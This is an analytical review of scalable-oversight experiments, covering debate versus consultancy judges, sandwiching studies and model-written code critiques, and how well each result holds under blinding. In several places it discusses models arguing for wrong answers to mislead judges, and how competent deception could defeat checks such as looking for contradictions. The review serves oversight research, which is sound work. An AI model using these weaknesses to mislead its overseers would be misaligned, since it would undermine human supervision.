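### Judges with opinions of their own

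Overseers will often have views about a question before they hear any arguments. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. These judges assessed factual claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o cited sources and argued for one answer in 448 sessions and for both answers in another 448.

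Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate started nearly two points ahead and finished about ten points ahead. If the correlation within judges is 0.05, as in the worked design, the margin of error on the final lead is about 7 points, which is still smaller than the lead.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
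|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Nearly all of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. These judges abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies but 8.6% of debates. Skeptics gained 7 points from debate and 5 from consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report a 4.7-point benefit of debate for skeptics, but this is the gap between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. The gap is also not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

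A later version, presented at NeurIPS, adds climate change as a second topic for human judges. Rahman and colleagues report in it that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 for climate change.

Judges in this experiment were only partly blinded to the answers, because they were already right more than 60% of the time at the start. Asking for their answers beforehand largely corrects for this. Prior knowledge also tends to help judges under both protocols, so it is more likely to shrink debate's lead than to create it.

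### Better than before, or better than guessing?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, also used no hidden text, but its topics were ones on which most people have only weak opinions. Its five experiments produced 507 human judgements, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on their question, but not among people who talked to a consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

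There is good evidence that debate judges ended up more accurate than they started (p = 0.028 after correcting for multiple tests).

But 57.6% is 53 people out of 92, and 92 coin tosses would land at least that far from half about 18% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%. So this group did better than its own first answers but not demonstrably better than guessing. Beating chance matters more for an overseer, because correcting a wrong first answer is of little use if the final answer is no more reliable than a guess.

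The paper contains more data on this point. In two of the other experiments, people read the same kind of debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Their percentages correspond to 80 right answers out of 127 and 57 out of 105. Together with the first group, that makes

(53 + 80 + 57)/(92 + 127 + 105) = 190/324 ≈ 58.6%

Before the debates, the 324 judges in the pooled data were right 157 times (48.5%). After the debates, their accuracy was about 10 points higher, not 16. Random guessing would produce a result that far from 50% only about 0.2% of the time, which suggests that debate raised judges' accuracy above chance. This calculation treats the answers as independent, but the questions come from only ten topics, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.2% implies.

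Debate's lead over consultancy is less certain. Even with all 324 debate judges included, it is about 10 points with a margin of error of 12. The researchers also ran the protocols as separate experiments. Consultancy judges earned an average of £11.48 an hour and judges in the first debate group earned £16.93, which may have affected how carefully they read. Consultancy judges also took part in a live chat, while debate judges read a prepared transcript.

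The change in confidence is worrying whatever debate's true lead in accuracy. Consultancy judges became slightly less accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, while debate judges' confidence rose from 58% to 68%. An overseer who relies on judges' confidence would trust the consultancy verdicts more, although they were no better than chance.

### Model judges with nothing hidden

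Researchers have mostly used language models as judges to test debate when the judge sees the same material as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judge models when the article was hidden from them. When nothing was hidden, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge model directly. It sometimes lowered accuracy, although it usually still beat consultancy.

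*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests one reason debate can fail. On coding and logic tasks where no information was hidden from the judge, debate did not help when the model criticizing the answer was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge can't learn about a mistake from debaters who don't recognize it.

The Buenos Aires team got similarly mixed results with model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a significant improvement for only one of its unprompted judges, GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is below chance. Several of these models already knew most of the answers, so the results are weak evidence about judges who don't.

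### Does debate check reasoning or pass on evidence?

Hiding the story is the most reliable form of answer blinding in these experiments. It also creates the main dispute about what they show. The dispute starts from an objection by Kenton and colleagues that the experts' only advantage is access to a document. Debate was supposed to let people follow and check arguments they couldn't have produced, but a judge who reads the decisive quote and picks the matching answer has not checked any difficult reasoning.

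Several results support this objection:

- In the first experiment of Parrish and colleagues, quotes raised accuracy by about five points, and adding arguments took away one or two.
- Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo debate transcripts with only quotes, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with only quotes and least accurate with only arguments. The prose seems to have helped the side with the wrong answer.
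- In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which also used *QuALITY*, the judge model was as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. If judges learned a lot from watching debaters answer each other, the second turn should have helped.

There is less evidence that judges use the debaters' exchange and not only the quotes. In the New York experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), yet judges did worse with consultants, so the amount of quoted text cannot explain why debate worked better. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when an opponent with the same text fails to refute it, which would mean that judges were using the exchange. But debate judges also saw quotes chosen by both sides, and that balance alone could explain the result.

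The two experiments without a hidden text do not settle the question either. Judges improved on COVID-19 and on unfamiliar science, but the debaters were still telling them facts they didn't know, for example that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The Buenos Aires team suggests that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

The objection seems right about what these experiments have measured, but passing on evidence is not trivial, because the debater with the wrong answer also chooses quotes and tries to make them mislead. A person overseeing an AI agent that has produced thousands of pages of logs is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story, and a protocol that reliably directs the overseer to the decisive page would be valuable. But the human experiments offer little reassurance to someone who has to judge a proof they can't follow.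 Even with logs, an overseer needs a way to verify quotes. Khan and colleagues note that without one, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it.

Researchers could use existing transcripts to run a direct test on people. One group of judges would read the full hidden-story debates, and another would read the same quotes with the arguments removed. If both groups did equally well, the arguments would be adding nothing beyond the choice of quotes.

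### Is a forced consultant a fair baseline?

The four experiments that found a benefit compared debate with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Critics object that nobody would use an adviser like that. A real assistant usually tries to give the right answer, so this comparison may make debate look better than it is. In March 2024 the researcher Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy as an alternative baseline.

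The size of the problem depends on how often the consultant is right. If judges are correct with probability h when the consultant argues for the right answer and w when it argues for the wrong one, and the consultant is right a fraction q of the time, then

accuracy = qh + (1 − q)w

With the human consultants in New York, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 60% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one. If consultants argue for the correct answer half the time, judges' accuracy is 74%. Consultancy would match debate's 84% if they argued for it about 86% of the time. For the COVID-19 claims, where the corresponding accuracies were 84% and 37%, consultancy would match debate's 70% if consultants argued for the correct answer only about 70% of the time. A consultant that chooses its own answer could easily be right that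 often, and the one Kenton and colleagues tested was right 88% of the time.

These figures hold only if judges would behave the same way with a more reliable consultant. They would probably trust it more, which would raise h and lower w. Even so, debate's ten-point lead clearly depends on the consultant being wrong half the time, so it is weak evidence of how debate would compare with a good assistant in ordinary use.

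However, an overseer also needs to know how often the judge catches a wrong answer, which matters more than average accuracy if a model is right about nearly everything but deceives its overseer on a few important questions. Dishonest consultants won 40% of the time in New York and 63% of the time on COVID-19, while the wrong side in debates won only 16% and 30% of the time. Only forced consultancy can reliably measure how often judges catch wrong answers, because a consultant that chooses its own answer may be wrong too rarely, or only on questions that are hard for everyone. It is therefore a fair test of the worst case, as long as readers don't treat the 50/50 average as a forecast.

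Debate also differs from consultancy in that the judge hears both answers defended and the two experts respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these differences using "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer from consultants who never see each other's work. Another variant, "ensembled consultancy", has the judge assess each case separately and averages the results.

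| Protocol (model judge) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate led single consultancy by nine points on both the easier and the harder questions. Its lead over double consultancy was almost zero on the easier questions and 3.7 points on the harder ones. For this judge, most of debate's advantage over single consultancy came from hearing both sides, and only a small part came from having the sides answer each other.

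Human judges may be different, since people could be better than a 2024 model at following a rebuttal. In the nearest human evidence, from Parrish and colleagues, judges did no better after reading rebuttals than after reading two independent arguments, but they could also read the story. None of the experiments that hid the story from people included double consultancy, where the judge gets two independent arguments. Adding it would be more useful than another comparison with a single consultant. If two independent arguments worked as well as a debate, developers could skip the rebuttals, which take longer and give a skilled liar more chances to confuse the judge.

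### Comparing studies in place of judges

None of the six human experiments randomly assigned judges to stronger or weaker blinding. Parrish and colleagues came close in a pilot for the two-turn experiment, in which judges answered from quotes or arguments alone and then saw the story, but every judge followed the same order. Rahman and colleagues used a language model as judge and varied the information given to the debaters, not the judge. Accuracy was slightly higher when the debaters had information about the judge's background and beliefs (78.5%) than when they didn't (77.3%).

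Whether a result holds under blinding therefore has to be inferred by comparing separate studies, as MetaBLIND did for medical trials. The studies differ in much more than blinding. For example, unlike the first experiment of Parrish and colleagues, that of Khan and colleagues hid the story from judges, but it also replaced the human writers with language models, lengthened the debates, trained the judges better, and removed the 90-second limit. Any of these changes could explain why debate failed in the earlier experiment and worked in the later one.

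The most informative comparison about blinding is between the New York experiment and Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used outside judges. If the researchers' expectations had produced the New York lead, it should have shrunk with outside judges, but it stayed at about ten points. The two experiments also used different debaters, which might have hidden some shrinkage, but probably not all of it.

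The experiments are not fully independent. Samuel Bowman is an author of the New York paper, the paper by Khan and colleagues, and both 2022 papers. Julian Michael, who led the New York work, is also an author of the COVID-19 paper. The Buenos Aires team shares no authors with the others. It found that debate beat consultancy by a similar margin, but it had too few judges to rule out chance. A larger experiment by an unconnected group, with judges randomly assigned to each protocol, would add more than further analysis of the existing data.

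| Claim about human judges | Blinding | Repetition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate beats single consultancy when the story is hidden | Strong for the answer; weak for the hypothesis in New York, better in Khan and colleagues | Found with human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, not with GPT-4; the two teams share an author | Holds, with a lead of about ten points |
| Debate beats having no arguments when the story is hidden | Strong for the answer, but the 60% baseline used other questions | One direct comparison with people | Holds, but the size of the gain is uncertain |
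| Debate helps judges who can read the story | Judges could check the answer themselves | No gain in two experiments by one team | Not supported for short written arguments |
| Debate beats single consultancy for judges with strong opinions | Loose for the answer, partly corrected by asking beforehand | Found for COVID-19, with a smaller lead for climate change; same team | Holds for COVID-19 judges with mainstream views; unproven for skeptics |
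| Debate makes judges more accurate on unfamiliar science | No hidden text; outside judges who each saw one topic | One team, several groups of judges | Better than their first answers; better than guessing only when the groups are pooled; lead over consultancy unproven |
| Debate lets judges check reasoning they could not produce | No human experiment separates reasoning from evidence | Mixed results, from model judges only | Untested |
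| Debate works because the experts answer each other | Hidden story, but only with a model judge | One comparison with double consultancy | Doubtful; hearing both sides may explain most of the lead |

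## Which sandwiching results hold when judges lack prior knowledge

In the strongest debate experiments, judges lack prior knowledge because they have not been shown the story. Participants in a sandwiching experiment must instead have less knowledge than the model they supervise. Researchers usually count the experiment a success if people working with an unreliable model do better than the people or the model alone. But people can achieve this without ever catching the model in a mistake, by combining the answers they know with correct answers from the model. Pooling knowledge in this way would not help an overseer whose model already has all the overseer's knowledge.

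### Ten people and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labeling company, and split them into two groups of five. One group answered questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology, with no time limit. The other group answered QuALITY questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. Each participant answered 100 four-option questions with the help of a chat model and then a different 100 without it.

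| Who answered | MMLU | *QuALITY*, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, weighted vote of four | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at step-by-step reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

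People with the model beat both themselves and the model by wide margins, though they stayed well short of the experts.

The scores come from four people per task. Besides the exam participant who scored 84% alone, the researchers dropped a reading participant who scored 89%, which also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues could not rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. With these two included, the average unaided scores would have been 62.6% and 56.7%. The table compares the same four people with and without the model, so the exclusions did not create the gains. But they removed the two people the model was least likely to help, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledge as a selection effect.

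After one knowledgeable person was dropped, the other four judges still had relevant knowledge. They scored 57% on MMLU, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and their combined vote without any help matched the model's best result. Answer blinding was therefore weak for the whole exam group.

Showing participants the right answer after every question seems to have mattered less. With the model's help, their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. They also did the unaided questions last, so anything they had learned would have made the model look less useful. Bowman and colleagues have a different worry about the feedback, which is that participants never had to work out whether a method was reliable without an answer key, as a real overseer would.

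Participants were also not blinded to the hypothesis. The researchers told those in the reading task that simply asking the assistant would get fewer than three quarters of the answers right, and that they wanted to see whether people could reach 80% or 90%. People who know the target may try harder when they have the assistant than when they don't, which could explain part of the gain over unaided people. But extra effort alone would not enable them to identify which of the model's answers were wrong.

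Bowman and colleagues do not think their results would justify using this method when the stakes are high, partly because participants were sometimes confident and wrong. At the maximum confidence of 99%, the four-person vote was right on 81% of exam questions and 88% of reading questions.

In one published conversation, a participant had to identify which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked about two of the options as separate true-or-false questions, restarting the chat in between so that the model could not simply repeat itself. The model's first answer was that democratic leadership had produced the most work. Its second was that "participative" leadership had beaten both the authoritarian and the democratic kind. The two answers contradict each other, but both rule out authoritarian leadership, which was the correct answer, and the participant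 chose democratic.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia and colleagues base their answer-or-defer explanation on the MMLU conversations. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate when they did not consult the model. They were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the chat, which is a way of cross-examining the model. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model, which used data supplied by Bowman's team.

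This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because hard questions probably cause both long conversations and wrong answers. A simple calculation gives another test. Suppose people know the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guess at random among the four options on the rest. Their unaided score on MMLU then implies

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k ≈ 0.43

If they answer those 43% themselves and accept the model's answer to the rest, their accuracy with the model should be

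0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

They actually scored 75.4%. Nobody needs to have spotted a single error by the model to explain the result.

The calculation makes two main assumptions. One is that people know what they know, so that they defer only when they would otherwise be guessing. This is reasonable for MMLU, where unaided participants were 54% confident on average and 57% accurate. The other is that the model's errors are independent of the people's, meaning that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. This is less plausible, because a question that is easy for people is often easy for a model too. Without that assumption, the prediction is

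accuracy = k + m − kr

where m is the model's accuracy on all the questions and r is its accuracy on the ones people know. If r were 70%, the prediction would fall to about 70%, and participants would have done five points better than the strategy allows. On the other hand, participants often asked the model to reason step by step. If this raised its accuracy to the 65.6% of its best result, deferring would have given them about 80%, and they did worse than that. The close match between 75.6% and 75.4% is partly luck, but the strategy can plausibly account for most or all of the gain.

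The formula also shows why Recchia and colleagues are concerned about stronger models. The advantage of the person and model together over the model alone is

k(1 − r)

which depends on people knowing things that the model gets wrong. As the model learns what people know, r approaches 1 and the advantage disappears, even if people know just as much as before.

### The reading task is harder to explain away

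For *QuALITY*, the same calculation gives k ≈ 0.31 and a predicted accuracy of

0.315 + 0.685 × 0.592 ≈ 72.0%

Participants scored 76.8%, nearly five points higher. Recchia and colleagues also found that the number of messages was 4.5 for both right and wrong answers. They argue that answering from knowledge could not have helped here, because participants had no time to read the story.

The 72% figure probably slightly overstates what the strategy would have earned. Unaided participants scored almost twice what guessing would give, so they must have found some answers in five minutes. But searching alone would have left them less time to question the model, and the calculation ignores this. Unaided participants also underestimated themselves, with an average confidence of 38% and an accuracy of 49%, so they would probably have deferred on some questions they could have answered.

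The five-point difference is still weak evidence by itself. With four people and 100 questions per condition, its margin of error is between 5 and 10 points, depending on how often the four made the same mistakes. If participants got answers as good as the model's best result (66.9%), deferring would have given them 77.3%. They might have been good at getting better answers from the model without being good at noticing bad ones.

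According to their notes, however, participants did check the model's answers. They asked the model for a quote that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. When the model paraphrased, they searched for a distinctive term it had used, such as "radium gun", and read the passage themselves. An overseer can do this without knowing the story beforehand, but needs a text they can search and understand, which the exam group did not have.

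This makes the reading task the better evidence that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The evidence would be much stronger if the researchers had asked participants for their own answers before letting them consult the model. The researchers could then have looked only at the questions participants did not know. Because participants answered different questions with and without help, nobody can now separate the questions they already knew the answers to from the ones they didn't.

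### Unfamiliar questions and a more accurate model

In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. Participants first answered each question on their own, then questioned a model for as long as they liked without using any other source, and answered again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers told participants about the tactics that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as restarting the chat to check for contradictions.

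The model was GPT-3.5, according to the conference version of the paper. In a longer version, Recchia and colleagues mention GPT-4 when they introduce the experiment but name GPT-3.5 in the methods. Each participant received four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when asked directly beforehand.

People got 55% right before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, significantly less than the model's 75%. They would have done better by accepting its direct answer every time. Applied to two-option questions, the earlier calculation implies that people knew only about 10% of the answers, so that

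0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 77.5%

was the most they could expect from answering what they knew and deferring on the rest.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Predicted from answering or deferring | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 57.2% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| *QuALITY*, five minutes | 48.6% | 59.2% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Study 1 | 55% | 75% | 77.5% | 71% |

Participants sometimes caught the model's mistakes. Of the 768 questions they saw, the model had originally answered 192 incorrectly, and participants got 72 of these right. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, and in 40, the participant had found a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Only one participant reported already knowing the answer. But participants scored 71% overall, so their skepticism also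 led them to get roughly 100 questions wrong that the model had originally answered correctly, more than the 72 they gained.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who went straight to the chat. Reading both arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved, but it made them more accurate on the questions the model had originally got wrong (p < 0.001). This is encouraging for oversight, and it fits the finding from experiments with model judges that much of debate's benefit comes from having arguments for both sides.

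This comparison calls for caution. The researchers had not preregistered it, and they told the group that read both arguments that at least one must contain a problem, since only one answer could be right. That warning alone might have made people more skeptical. A better control group would get the warning without the arguments. The group that read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

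Study 1 differs from Bowman and colleagues' study in more than prior knowledge. Its participants may have been less committed, practiced only during a tutorial of about 18 minutes, and faced a model much more accurate than they were. Any of these differences could explain why they did not beat the model. But the freelancers in Study 2, who worked for weeks and could search the web, did not beat GPT-4 either. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight protocol did better than people who simply consulted a leading model that chose its own answer.

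### What the evaluators knew when models wrote critiques

A model can help people evaluate work by pointing out possible flaws in it instead of answering questions. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in short summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Some evaluators also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit. To have flaws they knew in advance, the researchers had other workers write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-notice mistake.

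Evaluators found the planted mistake 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without them, a gain of 18 points with a margin of error of about 14 points. The evaluators did not seem to accept critiques indiscriminately, since the people who had planted the mistakes judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

None of the evaluators had seen the text before, so answer blinding was good. But they could read it for as long as they wanted, and it contained everything they needed. Saunders and colleagues therefore showed that critiques help people notice errors they could have found alone. This is useful because people often miss errors through inattention, but it doesn't show that critiques help people judge what they cannot check.

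The scorers' blinding is more doubtful. Assisted evaluators produced longer lists and rewrote only 15% of the model critiques they used, so the scorers could probably have recognized many of the assisted lists by their length and style, even if nobody told them which were which.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used stronger safeguards in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. Reviewers then compared critiques from several sources without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They did see the description of the bug, which is appropriate for scoring a critique but would give away the answer to someone writing one. No reviewer in the evaluation rated their own work. This mattered because, during training, contractors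 typically scored their own critiques higher than independent raters did.

McAleese and colleagues also checked whether adding a bug left recognizable traces. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, much like a content-free test for debates. Small models did badly, but performance improved steadily with size. CriticGPT had trained mostly on altered code, so it may have learned to recognize some of the contractors' habits. Recognizing those habits cannot explain its whole advantage, because reviewers also preferred its critiques to human ones for 63% of naturally occurring bugs. For planted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The contractors' habits may explain part of that difference, but the natural bugs were also easier for people to find.

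The most relevant result for oversight is that contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote reviews about as complete as the model's own, with fewer invented bugs. They often deleted the model's comments and seldom added new ones. They did more than defer to the model, because they were removing false claims.

But the contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review when working alone. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge a task required, for example of a particular software library. Even so, the experiment shows what experienced programmers can do with a model's help, not that someone who cannot program could filter the critiques equally well.

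In another test, reviewers had no description of a known bug. CriticGPT examined ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", and reviewers rechecked the ones in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two groups of answers were not equivalent, because only the first was limited to answers CriticGPT had flagged. The reviewers who saw critiques also knew what the alleged problem was, and may have agreed too readily. Some of the extra errors are surely real, but nobody can say how many without an independent check.

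### Few people in recent experiments

Researchers have published little new human evidence of this kind. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes its experiment as sandwiching. The system helps someone with no software expertise specify a website by asking simple multiple-choice and ranking questions. It then writes a requirements document, which the researchers score by how many of the intended requirements it contains.

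A language model simulated nearly all the users. The researchers also hired one non-expert, gave this person the intended requirements, and had them work through ten cases. The more questions this person answered, the better the documents matched the requirements. Giving the person the requirements makes sense for studying how a system finds out what a user wants, since users normally know this, but the experiment doesn't test whether someone can recognize a right answer without already knowing it.

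*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Which claims stand

People using a model scored higher on exam questions than either the model alone or the same people without it, but this is weak evidence of oversight. They could have reached that score by combining their own incomplete knowledge with the model's, and the advantage of doing so shrinks as models improve. The timed reading task is better evidence that people can check a model's answers without prior knowledge, although it rests on four people who could search the source. Critiques help people find errors in material they can inspect, and experienced programmers can filter out some of a model's false alarms.

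The evidence does not support the stronger claim that non-experts can supervise a more knowledgeable model when they have neither relevant knowledge nor a source to check. In Study 1, which came closest to testing this, people caught more than a third of the model's errors but would have been more accurate overall if they had always trusted it. The study used an early, often inconsistent model, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that deceives competently.

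A stronger experiment would first record people's answers without the model, then measure their accuracy with the model on the questions where they had only been guessing. On those questions, people who always accepted the model's answer would match its accuracy, so any higher score would have to come from how they question the model or check what it tells them.
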